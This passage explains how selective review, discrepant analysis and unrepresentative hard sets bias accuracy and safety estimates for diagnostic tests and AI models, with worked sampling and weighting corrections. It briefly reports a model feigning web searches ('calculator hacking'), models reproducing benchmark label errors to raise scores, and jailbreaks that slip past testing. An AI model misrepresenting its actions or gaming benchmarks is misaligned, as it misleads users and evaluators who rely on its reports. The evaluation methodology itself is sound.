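| New test | Old test | People | People who have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
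| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The tests agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A reliable third test on the nine disagreements supports the new test eight times. If the evaluators count those eight as agreements, the figure rises to 219, or 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the people they agree on, so the new test is correct for only 212 people, or 96.4%.

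The extra testing moves the estimate of sensitivity further from the true value, which is 44/51, or 86.3%. The estimate was 40/44, or 90.9%, in the original comparison and is 45/46, or 97.8%, in the revised one.

The revised agreement cannot be lower than the original, because re-testing can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. The FDA points out that even using a coin flip as the third test would raise the agreement.

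### How much the bias matters

Green and colleagues (1998) defended discrepant analysis for chlamydia tests in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. They compared its bias with the bias from scoring the new test against culture alone. For specificity, they found that the bias from discrepant analysis was small, and generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone.

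For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. Culture detects 70 of them and never reports a false infection. The new test detects 90% of infections, including 90% of those culture misses. It also wrongly reports an infection in nine of the 900 uninfected patients, so its true specificity is 99%. Measured against culture, the new test appears to have 36 false positives, made up of the nine real ones and 27 infections that culture missed, and its estimated specificity is 96.1%. A perfect third test reclassifies those 27 patients and raises the estimate to 99.0%.

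The effect on sensitivity is less predictable. In this example, comparison with culture gives the correct figure of 90%. Re-testing the new test's apparent false positives raises the estimate to 92.8%, which is too high because three infected patients whom both tests missed still count as healthy. If culture also reported a false infection in 1% of uninfected patients, the same re-testing would give about 85%, which is too low. Green and colleagues acknowledged that the estimate's accuracy depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly less.

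Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected even the defence of the method's specificity estimates, using a typical published example to argue that the method can substantially overestimate both sensitivity and specificity. Hadgu's more basic objection was that a new test should never help determine who has the disease, because its accuracy is supposed to be measured against that determination.

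The bias can be small if the two tests rarely make the same mistake. But the re-tested samples contain no information about how often they do, so a laboratory can't use them to tell whether its own bias is small.

The FDA's guidance advises manufacturers not to calculate sensitivity, specificity or agreement from the revised results. Re-testing disagreements with a reliable third test can show which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 209 articles in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* and likewise concluded that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended.

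### The same arithmetic for a model

Suppose a model agrees with the reference label on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, so its measured accuracy is 90%. Someone then tosses a coin for each of the other 100 items and changes the label to the model's answer if it lands heads. About 50 labels change, and the model's measured accuracy rises to about 95%, although nobody has learned anything about the items.

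Now suppose a competent adjudicator reviews the 100 disagreements and finds the model right on 45. The revised accuracy is 94.5%. But 18 of the 900 agreements, which the adjudicator didn't review, are shared errors, so the model is really right on 900 − 18 + 45 = 927 items, or 92.7%.

If a is the original accuracy, r is the share of disagreements on which the model is right, and s is the share of agreements that are shared errors, then

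revised accuracy = a + r(1 − a),

true accuracy = a + r(1 − a) − sa.

In this example, the original figure was 2.7 points too low and the revised figure is 1.8 points too high, so the review helped a little. With 45 shared errors instead of 18, the original 90% would have been exactly right. The adjudicator learns r from reviewing the disagreements but learns nothing about s.

Shared errors are a particular concern with AI because models can learn the mistakes in a benchmark's labels. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) measures this in speech recognition by counting how often a model reproduces a mistake in the reference transcript that the audio contradicts. Each reproduced mistake improves the model's score. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that audits based on disagreement underestimate severe label bias, because a model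 that has learned the faulty labels no longer disagrees with them.

### ImageNet's revised scores

In the partial review of ImageNet that produced ImageNet-Major, Vasudevan and colleagues overturned 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes by the classifier ViT-3B, which raised its accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. They acknowledge that they never reviewed images for which every model they evaluated gave the same wrong answer as the label.

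By the formula above, the classifier's true accuracy would fall back to 96.3% if about 1.7% of its agreements were shared errors. Vasudevan and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.8% of ImageNet's original labels were wrong. The rate of shared errors should be much lower, because earlier reviewers had already improved the labels in this subset and a good classifier won't repeat most of the remaining mistakes, but nobody has measured that rate. The review is good evidence that many of the apparent mistakes were not clear mistakes, but the classifier's accuracy is 97.9% only if all the unreviewed agreements are correct.

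Partial review also makes it harder to compare models. A second classifier, Greedy Soups, initially scored 98.1% on the revised labels, but nobody had reviewed 198 of its predictions. The panel reviewed them and found that 92 were correct or had a problematic label, which raised its score to 98.6%. Without this review, its lead over ViT-3B would have been 0.2 points instead of 0.7.

The revised labels also put both classifiers ahead of the best human labeller. On a sample of 1,000 images, the labeller's score rose only from 97.3% to 97.4%, while ViT-3B scored 97.8%. Earlier reviewers had already examined the labeller's answers, so the labeller was at less of a disadvantage than the small rise suggests. But the new panel reviewed ViT-3B's mistakes again and overturned 158 of them, and it did not review the labeller's mistakes again. This difference in treatment could account for ViT-3B's lead,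 which is about four images in 1,000.

### Labels repaired with a model's help

Models sometimes supply the new labels. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, repaired MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had helped produce the original labels. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate all 1,047 test labels five times without seeing the originals, and generally accepted an answer if at least four runs agreed. This gave 887 new labels, of which 286 conflicted with the old ones.

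Gemini recalculated every label, so which labels could change did not depend on the tested models' disagreements. In this respect the repair is better than discrepant analysis. But the three physicians reviewed only items on which the old and new labels disagreed. They recalculated 50 items, which the team had chosen from the largest disagreements. Their answers matched the new label on 37 items (74%) and the old one on ten (20%).

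This is good evidence that the new labels are better where the two sets differ widely, but not that 80% of all the original labels are wrong. It also doesn't show whether the labels are correct on the 601 items where old and new agreed, since GPT-4 and Gemini may have made the same mistake. Running Gemini five times doesn't solve this problem, because a model that misapplies a scoring rule may do so on every run.

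Four leading models scored 16 to 23 points higher on the new labels. Some of this gain may come from mistakes they share with Gemini. If Gemini was wrong on 26% of the other 236 changed labels, as it was in the physicians' sample, about 7% of the 887 items would still have a wrong label, and a model that made all the same mistakes would gain about seven undeserved points. The actual error rate could be lower, since Ye and colleagues also corrected recurring mistakes that the physicians had exposed. Even seven points is less than half of the smallest gain, so the original labels probably understated the models' ability.

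*False Confidence* (2026) measured how much a system's score can rise when it is graded against a related model's labels instead of experts'. One model's outlines of the bones in 76 neck images scored 0.897 against expert outlines, on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. The same outlines scored 0.973 against those of another model that had trained on some of the same expert labels. The choice of reference caused the whole difference. The model-drafted corrections in HLE-Verified could have a similar bias.

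### Who gets checked, and who sets the label

These examples involve two biases that often occur together. Verification bias arises when the choice of items to check depends on the result under test. Incorporation bias arises when the label depends partly on the tested system's output.

Reviewing only a model's disagreements is an extreme case of verification bias, because the agreements are never checked. The audit of SWE-bench Pro had a milder form of this bias, since tasks that passed the automatic filter did not get the full review.

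Verification bias does no harm if researchers limit their conclusions to the items they checked. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged a question if at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Among about 1,000 flagged questions that were checked, the key was wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. The researchers report 23.8% as the precision of their flags, not as the benchmarks' error rate.

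A recent set of mathematical proofs shows how verification bias can enter while builders collect items. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that try to reject invalid proofs without rejecting valid ones. One of its test sets, Putnam100, has 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to problems from a mathematics competition. The valid ones are official solutions. To get invalid ones, the team had three models write solutions, had GPT-5.5 grade them against the official ones, and kept only those it rejected. Human experts then confirmed that these were invalid.

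The labels should therefore be reliable, but wrong solutions that GPT-5.5 accepted never reached the experts. The errors in the set are probably easier to notice than those in invalid solutions generally. Suppose GPT-5.5 catches 90% of invalid solutions, and a proof checker rejects 70% of those but only 20% of the ones GPT-5.5 misses. The proof checker would score 70% on the set, although it rejects only 65% of all invalid solutions.

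The comparison between methods is less affected. With at most 5% of valid solutions wrongly rejected, the team's method rejected 70.4% of the invalid solutions in Putnam100, compared with 38.4% for a vote among repeated judgements by the same model. On a set of research-level problems with labels assigned by people, the rates were 58.0% and 35.9%.

Nie, Ye and colleagues re-examined all 200 solutions in a third set, Hard2Verify. They changed five of the 42 "valid" labels to "invalid". One of the five solutions relied on a false claim about how a rectangle can be divided into smaller ones. Reviewing only the solutions where a proof checker disagreed with the label would have missed any of the five that the checker had also accepted.

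Putnam100 has verification bias but not incorporation bias, because GPT-5.5 was not one of the proof checkers in the main comparison. A benchmark can also have incorporation bias alone, for example if every label is drafted by a model that later takes the test and then reviewed by experts. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that evaluators can avoid incorporation bias by building the reference from several tests other than the one they are evaluating.

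### Hand-picked disputes

Researchers can also bias a review by choosing which disagreements to send to the adjudicators. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rated whether AI could greatly speed up each of 18,796 work tasks. While developing their index, they asked three models and four people to rule on tasks where its label differed from one based on an older index. The adjudicators saw the two labels in random order and did not know where either came from.

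However, the researchers had favoured tasks that were easy to relate to and cases where their own label had a visible advantage. They say that any preference measured on these items is "favorable to our labels by construction", and they do not use the results as evidence.

Blinding can't correct this kind of selection. Suppose two indices disagree on 200 tasks, and the new one is right on 80 of them. If the new index's builders pick 40 of those 80 and 10 of the other 120 for review, perfectly fair adjudicators will rule for the new index 80% of the time, even though it is right on only 40% of all 200 disagreements.

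Mouchel and colleagues disclose two further problems. The comparison used the older index's averages over occupations instead of its actual ratings of the tasks. The models acting as judges may also have favoured the new labels because models of the same generation had produced them. The researchers say that a fair comparison would draw disputed tasks at random, use the older index's actual labels, repeat the judgements with the order swapped, and employ people with experience of the occupations. This would show which index is right more often on disputed tasks, but it would not reveal tasks on which both are wrong.

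### Reviewing a sample of the agreements

The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well. The FDA considers both this review and a reliable method for deciding who is right essential for an unbiased estimate.

In the earlier example, the model agreed with the label on 900 items, and 18 of these agreements were shared errors. An adjudicator who reviews 100 of the 900 can expect to find two shared errors. Finding two would imply an error rate of 2%, or 18 errors among the 900, and lower the estimated accuracy from 94.5% to 92.7%. The table shows what the adjudicator would learn from different amounts of review, assuming that each sample contains exactly its expected share of errors.

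| Agreements reviewed | Shared errors found | Estimated accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 94.5%, if there are no shared errors | Cannot be calculated |
| 100 | 2 | 92.7% | 88.2% to 94.0% |
| 300 | 6 | 92.7% | 90.6% to 93.7% |
| 900 | 18 | 92.7% | Exact for these items |

Reviewing 100 agreements is enough to suggest that 94.5% is too high, but not to establish that the model is better than its original 90%, because the interval extends below 90%. Reviewing 300 would settle this question. A sample of 100 also has about a 12% chance of containing no shared errors, in which case the adjudicator could conclude only that the shared-error rate is probably below about 3%.

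The adjudicator also has to be very accurate, because there are so few errors to find. If the adjudicator wrongly overturns 2% of correct agreements, a sample of 100 will produce about two false errors as well as two real ones, doubling the estimated error rate. Having a second expert check every overturned agreement would remove most of these mistakes with little extra work. Some versions of discrepant analysis also re-test some agreements. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that the third test is itself imperfect, and say that further research is needed on whether these versions remove the bias.

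### The Begg–Greenes correction

Reviewers often check flagged items much more thoroughly than unflagged ones. In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this, which can be used to estimate the recall of an error detector:

recall = P₁q₁ / (P₁q₁ + P₀q₀).

P₁ and P₀ are the shares of all items that the detector flagged and did not flag. Among the items that someone checked, q₁ is the share of flagged items with an error, and q₀ is the share of unflagged items with one. The false-alarm rate has a similar formula:

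false-alarm rate = P₁(1 − q₁) / (P₁(1 − q₁) + P₀(1 − q₀)).

The health service's critics flagged 1,600 of its 50,000 answers, and pharmacists confirmed errors in 400. Suppose the pharmacists now check a random 5% of the 48,400 unflagged answers, or 2,420, and find five errors. If the health service counted each checked answer once, it would conclude that its critics had caught 400 of 405 errors, a recall of 99%. Their false-alarm rate would appear to be 33%, because they had flagged 1,200 of the 3,615 sound answers that the pharmacists checked.

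The correction counts each unflagged answer in the sample as 20, so five errors in the sample imply about 100 among all the unflagged answers. Recall is then 400/500, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is about 2.4%. The recall estimate is still imprecise because it depends on only five errors. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 93%, even though checking the sample would take about 200 hours at five minutes per answer.

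The correction assumes that, among answers with the same flag status, those with errors are as likely to be checked as those without. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and a random sample satisfies it. If the pharmacists instead checked unflagged answers that patients had complained about, they would probably find a higher error rate than in the other unflagged answers, and the formula would underestimate recall. The health service could fix this by recording complaints and estimating the error rate separately for answers with and without complaints, as long as it checked some of each.

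The same assumption is a problem when people check a model's judgements. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), a model judged whether chatbots admitted to being AI, and people checked a sample chosen partly based on the judge's predictions. The researchers used the sample to explore how the judge's errors might change their results, but they warn that the error rates are not calibrated estimates for the whole population.

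The results of a review that covers only disagreements can't be corrected, because the correction formula requires an error rate for the agreements, which can't be estimated without checking some of them.

### Hiding the sides and keeping the original score

Adjudicators may favour the official label out of respect for it, or favour the model because they know the audit is looking for bad labels. Builders can reduce both biases by hiding the source of each answer. They can also include items on which the model and the label agree, and have adjudicators work out their own answer first, so that adjudicators can't tell which items are disputed. The physicians who checked MedCalc-Bench mostly worked this way, without seeing either the old or the new label.

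Current medical studies also keep the original comparison. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared a new test for 22 respiratory targets with an established one on 1,482 samples. An independent laboratory that did not know the earlier results used a third product to re-test the samples on which the two tests disagreed. The researchers reported its findings separately and left the main results unchanged. *AutoVerifier* (2026) does the same with an automated grader. The researchers examined 80 of the grader's disagreements with benchmark labels to understand what had gone wrong, but still scored the grader on the original labels.

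Benchmark builders have a good reason to go further, because a label they know to be wrong should not stay in the set. They can correct it in a new version and still publish the original score. For the model in the worked example, they could report 90.0% on the original labels, 94.5% after reviewing its disagreements, and an estimated 92.7% after sampling 100 agreements, with the interval of 88.2% to 94.0%. Before comparing the model with another on the corrected labels, they would need to review the other model's disagreements in the same way.

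## What a score says about typical use

A score on a selected set measures performance on the items in that set. To learn what it implies for ordinary use, an evaluator first has to name the target population, such as every question patients will ask a chatbot next year, and then work out which of those cases had no chance of entering the set.

Some cases never reach the source pool. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, and they say their rates best represent the remaining traffic. Their study therefore can't show, for example, how often a model misreads an attached blood test. Every pool also lacks the questions people will ask after it is collected.

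The selection rule then removes far more. If only flagged items can enter the set, every unflagged item has an inclusion probability of zero.

### The failures outside the hard set

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot handles 100,000 interactions in a month, and critics flag 2% of them.

| | Interactions | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 0.5% | 490 |
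| All | 100,000 | 1.29% | 1,290 |

The chatbot fails 40% of the time on a hard set made from the flagged interactions, about 31 times its 1.29% failure rate in actual use.

Multiplying 40% by the flagged share gives 0.8%, which underestimates the pharmacy's overall failure rate because it leaves out the 490 failures among unflagged interactions, or 38% of all failures. An interaction the critics flag is 80 times as likely to be a failure as an unflagged one. But there are 49 times as many unflagged interactions, so even a very low failure rate among them produces many failures.

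### Weighting each item by its chance of entering

An evaluator who knows every item's inclusion probability can undo the selection. Let N be the number of cases in the target population and pᵢ the chance that case i enters the set. Let yᵢ be 1 if the system fails the case and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the items in the set. Case i adds yᵢ/pᵢ to the sum with probability pᵢ and adds nothing otherwise, so on average it adds pᵢ × yᵢ/pᵢ = yᵢ. The expected sum is therefore the number of failures in the whole population.

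Suppose the pharmacy reviews all 2,000 flagged interactions and a random 1,000 of the other 98,000. Each flagged failure counts once, because its inclusion probability is 1. Each unflagged failure counts 98 times, because its inclusion probability is 1/98. If the reviewers find 800 flagged failures and five unflagged ones, the estimate is 800 + 5 × 98 = 1,290 failures, which is correct. (The health service's corrected estimate of its critics' recall used the same weighting.)

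The formula fails if some cases have zero probability of entering the hard set. An unflagged case that cannot enter adds nothing to the estimate at any weight, whether or not the chatbot failed it. The hard set would look the same if the chatbot failed none of the unflagged interactions or 5% of them, but the overall failure rate would be 0.8% in the first scenario and 5.7% in the second.

Unknown selection probabilities cause a different error. Suppose a set consists of failures that users reported, and the evaluator assumes that users report 10% of all failures, when they actually report 10% of obvious failures and 1% of subtle ones. If there were 1,000 of each, the set would contain 110 failures. The evaluator would multiply by ten and estimate 1,100 failures instead of the actual 2,000.

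Reviewing a small random sample of unflagged cases fixes both problems, because every case in the pool then has a known chance of review. But the estimate remains imprecise because the sample contains few failures. The table assumes that the pharmacy has reviewed all the flagged interactions and finds exactly the expected number of failures among the rest.

| Unflagged interactions reviewed | Hours at five minutes each | Failures found | 95% interval for the overall failure rate |
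|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 | 1 | 0.8% to 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 83 | 5 | 1.0% to 1.9% |
| 5,000 | 417 | 25 | 1.1% to 1.5% |

After 83 hours of extra work, the pharmacy still can't tell a failure rate of 1% from one nearly twice as high. But even 200 reviews would rule out a rate of 5.7%, which the hard set alone could not.

### Stratified sampling

The pharmacy has been using a simple form of stratified sampling: it divides the population into groups (strata) and takes a random sample from each. To estimate the overall failure rate, it multiplies each group's failure rate in the sample by that group's share of the population, then adds the results. This is equivalent to inverse-probability weighting, because each item's probability of being included is the fraction of its group that was sampled.

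For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each group's share of the labels is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. The standard deviation is 0.49 for the flagged interactions and 0.07 for the rest. Given the sizes of the two groups, the flagged group should get only about an eighth of the labels.

| How the pharmacy spends 1,000 labels | Failures it can expect to find | Standard error of the overall failure rate |
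|---|---|---|
| 900 flagged, 100 unflagged | about 360 | 0.69 points |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | about 200 | 0.31 points |
| 124 flagged, 876 unflagged | about 54 | 0.25 points |
| Simple random sample of everything | about 13 | 0.36 points |

The split that finds the most failures gives the worst estimate, nearly twice as imprecise as a simple random sample. The best split is as precise as a random sample of about 2,000, so it halves the number of labels needed.

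These calculations use standard deviations that an evaluator wouldn't know in advance. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested using an automatic judge's scores in place of that knowledge. They took existing collections of human labels, revealed only the labels each method selected, and compared the result with the average over all the labels.

Sorting items into ten bins by score and sampling each bin in proportion to its size reduced error. On three collections of human preferences, sampling without the bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. On AttributedQA, in which people judged whether a system's cited evidence supported its answers, the error without bins was up to three times as high. Shuffling the scores removed the benefit, so it came from the information in the scores.

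Using the judge's confidence to shift labels between bins was riskier. Across 19 systems on AttributedQA, its effect on error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in the top bin as almost certainly well supported, so the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to five. People had found only 77% of those answers supported. An overconfident judge can therefore shift labels away from the failures an evaluator most needs to find.

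The savings from unequal sampling can also be small. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers two groups in which a judge explains 60% and 30% of the variation in human ratings. Sampling the groups at different rates requires barely 2% fewer human reviews than sampling them at the same rate.

### Active testing

Active testing chooses which items to label by using a surrogate model that takes less compute to run than the tested system. The surrogate predicts which items the system is likely to fail or which have the most uncertain outcomes. The evaluator samples those items with higher probability, labels them and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. As long as every item has some chance of selection, a poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

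Active testing used to require too much computation for large models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that the surrogate model can be smaller than the tested model, can learn from a few examples in its prompt, and doesn't need updating as labels arrive. Their approach estimated performance more accurately than standard practice did, and with less data.

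How impressive this is depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues adapted a related method, which directs labels towards items with uncertain predictions. It beat evenly spread sampling within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but beat proportional sampling from score bins for only four.

Using early labels to decide where to collect later ones can also make an evaluator overconfident. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used a first batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest. When they limited how far the first batch could shift the allocation, the error was lower for 17 of the 19 systems than when they relied on the judge's scores alone. But the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

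Some methods don't select tasks at random. For their tests of coding agents, Ayyad and colleagues grouped tasks by past results, then chose from each group the tasks on which the agent's recorded behaviour had been most typical. Using 10% of the tasks cut the number of tokens from 3.44 billion to 345 million and kept the median error below 5%. But because every task's inclusion probability is either 0 or 1, weighting can't correct the result if a new version starts failing tasks outside the subset.

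### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, uses a model's verdicts in the estimate itself. A judge model first grades every case in the population. People then label a random sample, and the evaluator uses their labels to correct the judge's average:

estimate = average judge verdict on all cases + average of (human label − judge verdict) on the sample.

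If the judge overcounts failures, the second term is negative and corrects the estimate downward. The uncertainty comes only from the second term, so a judge that usually agrees with people requires fewer labels.

When failures are rare, a judge must be right nearly always to reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the pharmacy chatbot's 1,290 failures and raises false alarms on 0.5% of the sound interactions. The pharmacy then needs about 41% fewer labels than a simple random sample without a judge would require for the same precision. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, it needs about 73% more labels than it would without the judge, because correcting for roughly 2,000 false alarms adds more noise than the judge removes.

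A later version of the method avoids this loss by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight, which can be small if the judge is poor. At the best weight, the fraction of labels saved equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, which is 54% for the first judge and 27% for the second. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels, which reduces the saving.

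Current judges can be weak predictors on some tasks. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If the two outcomes were equally common, a judge with that agreement rate could reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about 13%. Using its verdicts without a weight would increase that number by about 27%. The paper's remedy is to train a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and to use the judge's verdicts only in those cases.

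Stratification and prediction-powered inference both use the judge's scores, so their benefits overlap. After Liu and colleagues sorted items into ten score bins, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. They recommend starting with proportional sampling from score bins and an ordinary weighted average of the human labels.

The correction doesn't work if the human labels come only from the hard set. It depends on knowing the judge's mistakes across the whole population, and a judge that misses many failures among flagged interactions may make quite different mistakes on the other 98%.

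### Detectors when errors are rare

An error detector's results also depend on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad items (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of sound ones (its specificity). The table shows its results on 10,000 items.

| Share of items that are bad | Bad items caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
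| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Builders often make half the items in a detector test bad. If a detector has 95% precision on such a test, 5% of its alarms there are false. In a service where only 1% of answers are bad, about 85% of its alarms would be false. To keep 95% precision in that service, it would need a specificity of about 99.95%.

This conversion assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the evaluation set. They often change with the mix of cases, an effect medical researchers call spectrum bias. A blood test may catch nearly all advanced cancers but few early ones, so its sensitivity is higher in a hospital ward than in a screening programme.

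Suppose an error detector catches 95% of obvious errors and 45% of subtle ones. If 90% of the errors in a test set are obvious, its sensitivity on the set is 90%. If only 40% of the errors in ordinary use are obvious, its sensitivity there is 65%.

The sound answers in a disputed set also matter, because they tend to look suspicious enough that someone once objected to them. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of these might flag only 1% of ordinary sound answers. If 1% of answers were bad and sensitivity were 65%, its precision would be about 40%, well above the 15% in the table. A selected set can therefore make a detector look worse than it is, and the direction of the error isn't obvious in advance.

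*Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, the study of models that grade answers, shows how an overall score depends on the mix of errors in the set. On its subset chosen by graders' errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time overall, but only 59.2% of the time when the flaw was a missing qualification. Its overall score would be much lower on medical advice in which most flaws were of this kind. If builders report results for each kind of error, users can estimate a score for their own mix.

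### No failures in a small set

Suppose the pharmacy tests a new chatbot on 68 emergency questions, and the chatbot gets them all right. If its true failure rate on such questions were p, it would pass all 68 with probability (1 − p)⁶⁸. This probability falls to 5% when p is 4.3%, so the result is compatible with any failure rate up to about 4%. The rule of three approximates this 95% upper limit as 3/n after n trials without a failure, which gives 4.4% here.

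The set is also too small for close comparisons. If a second chatbot fails three of the 68 questions and the first fails none, the gap could be due to chance. When two equally good chatbots differ on three questions, and each question is equally likely to favor either one, the same chatbot will do better on all three a quarter of the time.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a model's harm rate is 1%, it takes 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public safety test, the odds that its harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are large enough for common harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

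These limits assume independent draws from the population of interest. If the pharmacy's staff wrote the 68 questions themselves, the 4% limit applies at best to the kinds of questions they thought of. If 20 of the questions are variations on chest pain, the set also provides less evidence than 68 independent questions would.

### Hard sets compared with real traffic

Williams and colleagues compared a hard set with real use most directly. They took conversations from an earlier model's real traffic, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader model labelled these replies, and the failure rate served as a forecast. The same grader labelled a sample of the new model's real traffic after its release.

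The team compared these forecasts with OpenAI's hard set of conversations that earlier models had handled badly. For three successive releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, they checked whether each method had predicted the direction of change in nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed traffic predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the hard set did so in seven.

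Three of the hard set's six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the hard set, so it couldn't show a change. Without those three, the hard set was right in seven of ten cases. That is better than guessing, but ten cases are too few to say by how much.

Scores on a hard set can follow each change and still mislead over a longer period, as they did for hate content. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the team's figures.

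| Model | Failure rate on the hard set | Failures per 100,000 replies in real traffic | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | about 1,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | about 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |

The two rates moved in the same direction at every release. Yet overall, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the hard-set rate halved while the rate in real traffic more than tripled, so no fixed factor would have converted one rate into the other. Some of the rise in the real-traffic rate may reflect changes in what users asked or in the instructions that OpenAI gives its models, but a forecast of failures in use has to account for those changes too.

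From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on the hard set for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real traffic rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Replayed traffic also gave the wrong direction for this change, the only large change for which it did.

Replaying traffic has other weaknesses. For GPT-5.4, the team's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many of them barely changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. The same grader model also labelled both the forecasts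 and the real traffic, so the comparison can't be used to find failures that the grader overlooks.

Outsiders rarely have access to private traffic, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. This is weak evidence, but an outside auditor can collect it without a developer's permission.

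In 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to improve how it responds to people in distress, and measured the effect on both difficult test conversations and real traffic. The Decoder reports that compliance with OpenAI's rules in the tests rose from 27% to 92% on conversations about psychosis, from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence, which means failures fell by 89%, 61% and 94%. In real traffic, undesired responses fell by 65% to 80%, according to Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*. By OpenAI's own measurements, the improvement on the difficult tests was roughly the same size as the improvement in real traffic.

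### Why builders still want unrepresentative sets

A hard set can detect an improvement with far fewer labels than a random sample. Suppose a new version of the pharmacy's chatbot fails 20% of flagged interactions instead of 40% and is otherwise unchanged. A test with the usual settings (a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real change) needs about 80 flagged items per version. In random samples of all interactions, the same improvement lowers the failure rate from 1.29% to 0.89%, and detecting it takes more than 10,000 items per version. OpenAI cites this precision as one reason for choosing difficult examples.

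Representative samples are also of little use for finding rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. Anthropic describes a jailbreak that seems completely ineffective after thousands of test attempts but works after a million in the real world. Its researchers try to forecast such failures by extrapolating from the ones they can observe.

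A targeted test can provide much stronger evidence about these failures. In an example from Kaur, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If random prompts elicited harm from the unsafe model once in 1,000 attempts and from the safe one once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 attempts without harm to provide the same evidence. However, an attack that succeeds equally often against both models provides no evidence about which one is being tested, even if its success rate is high.

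An evaluator can estimate frequency even from a deliberately skewed sample, if they know how skewed it is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The researchers make unsafe versions of the model, which give such answers far more often, and then correct for the difference in probability. This is inverse-probability weighting again, applied to a model's possible outputs instead of a pool of items.

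Regression tests don't need a target population because they check whether a known failure has come back, and one recurrence is enough to show that it has. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. The pharmacy would likewise want to rerun the warfarin conversation on every new version of its chatbot, even if few of its customers take warfarin.

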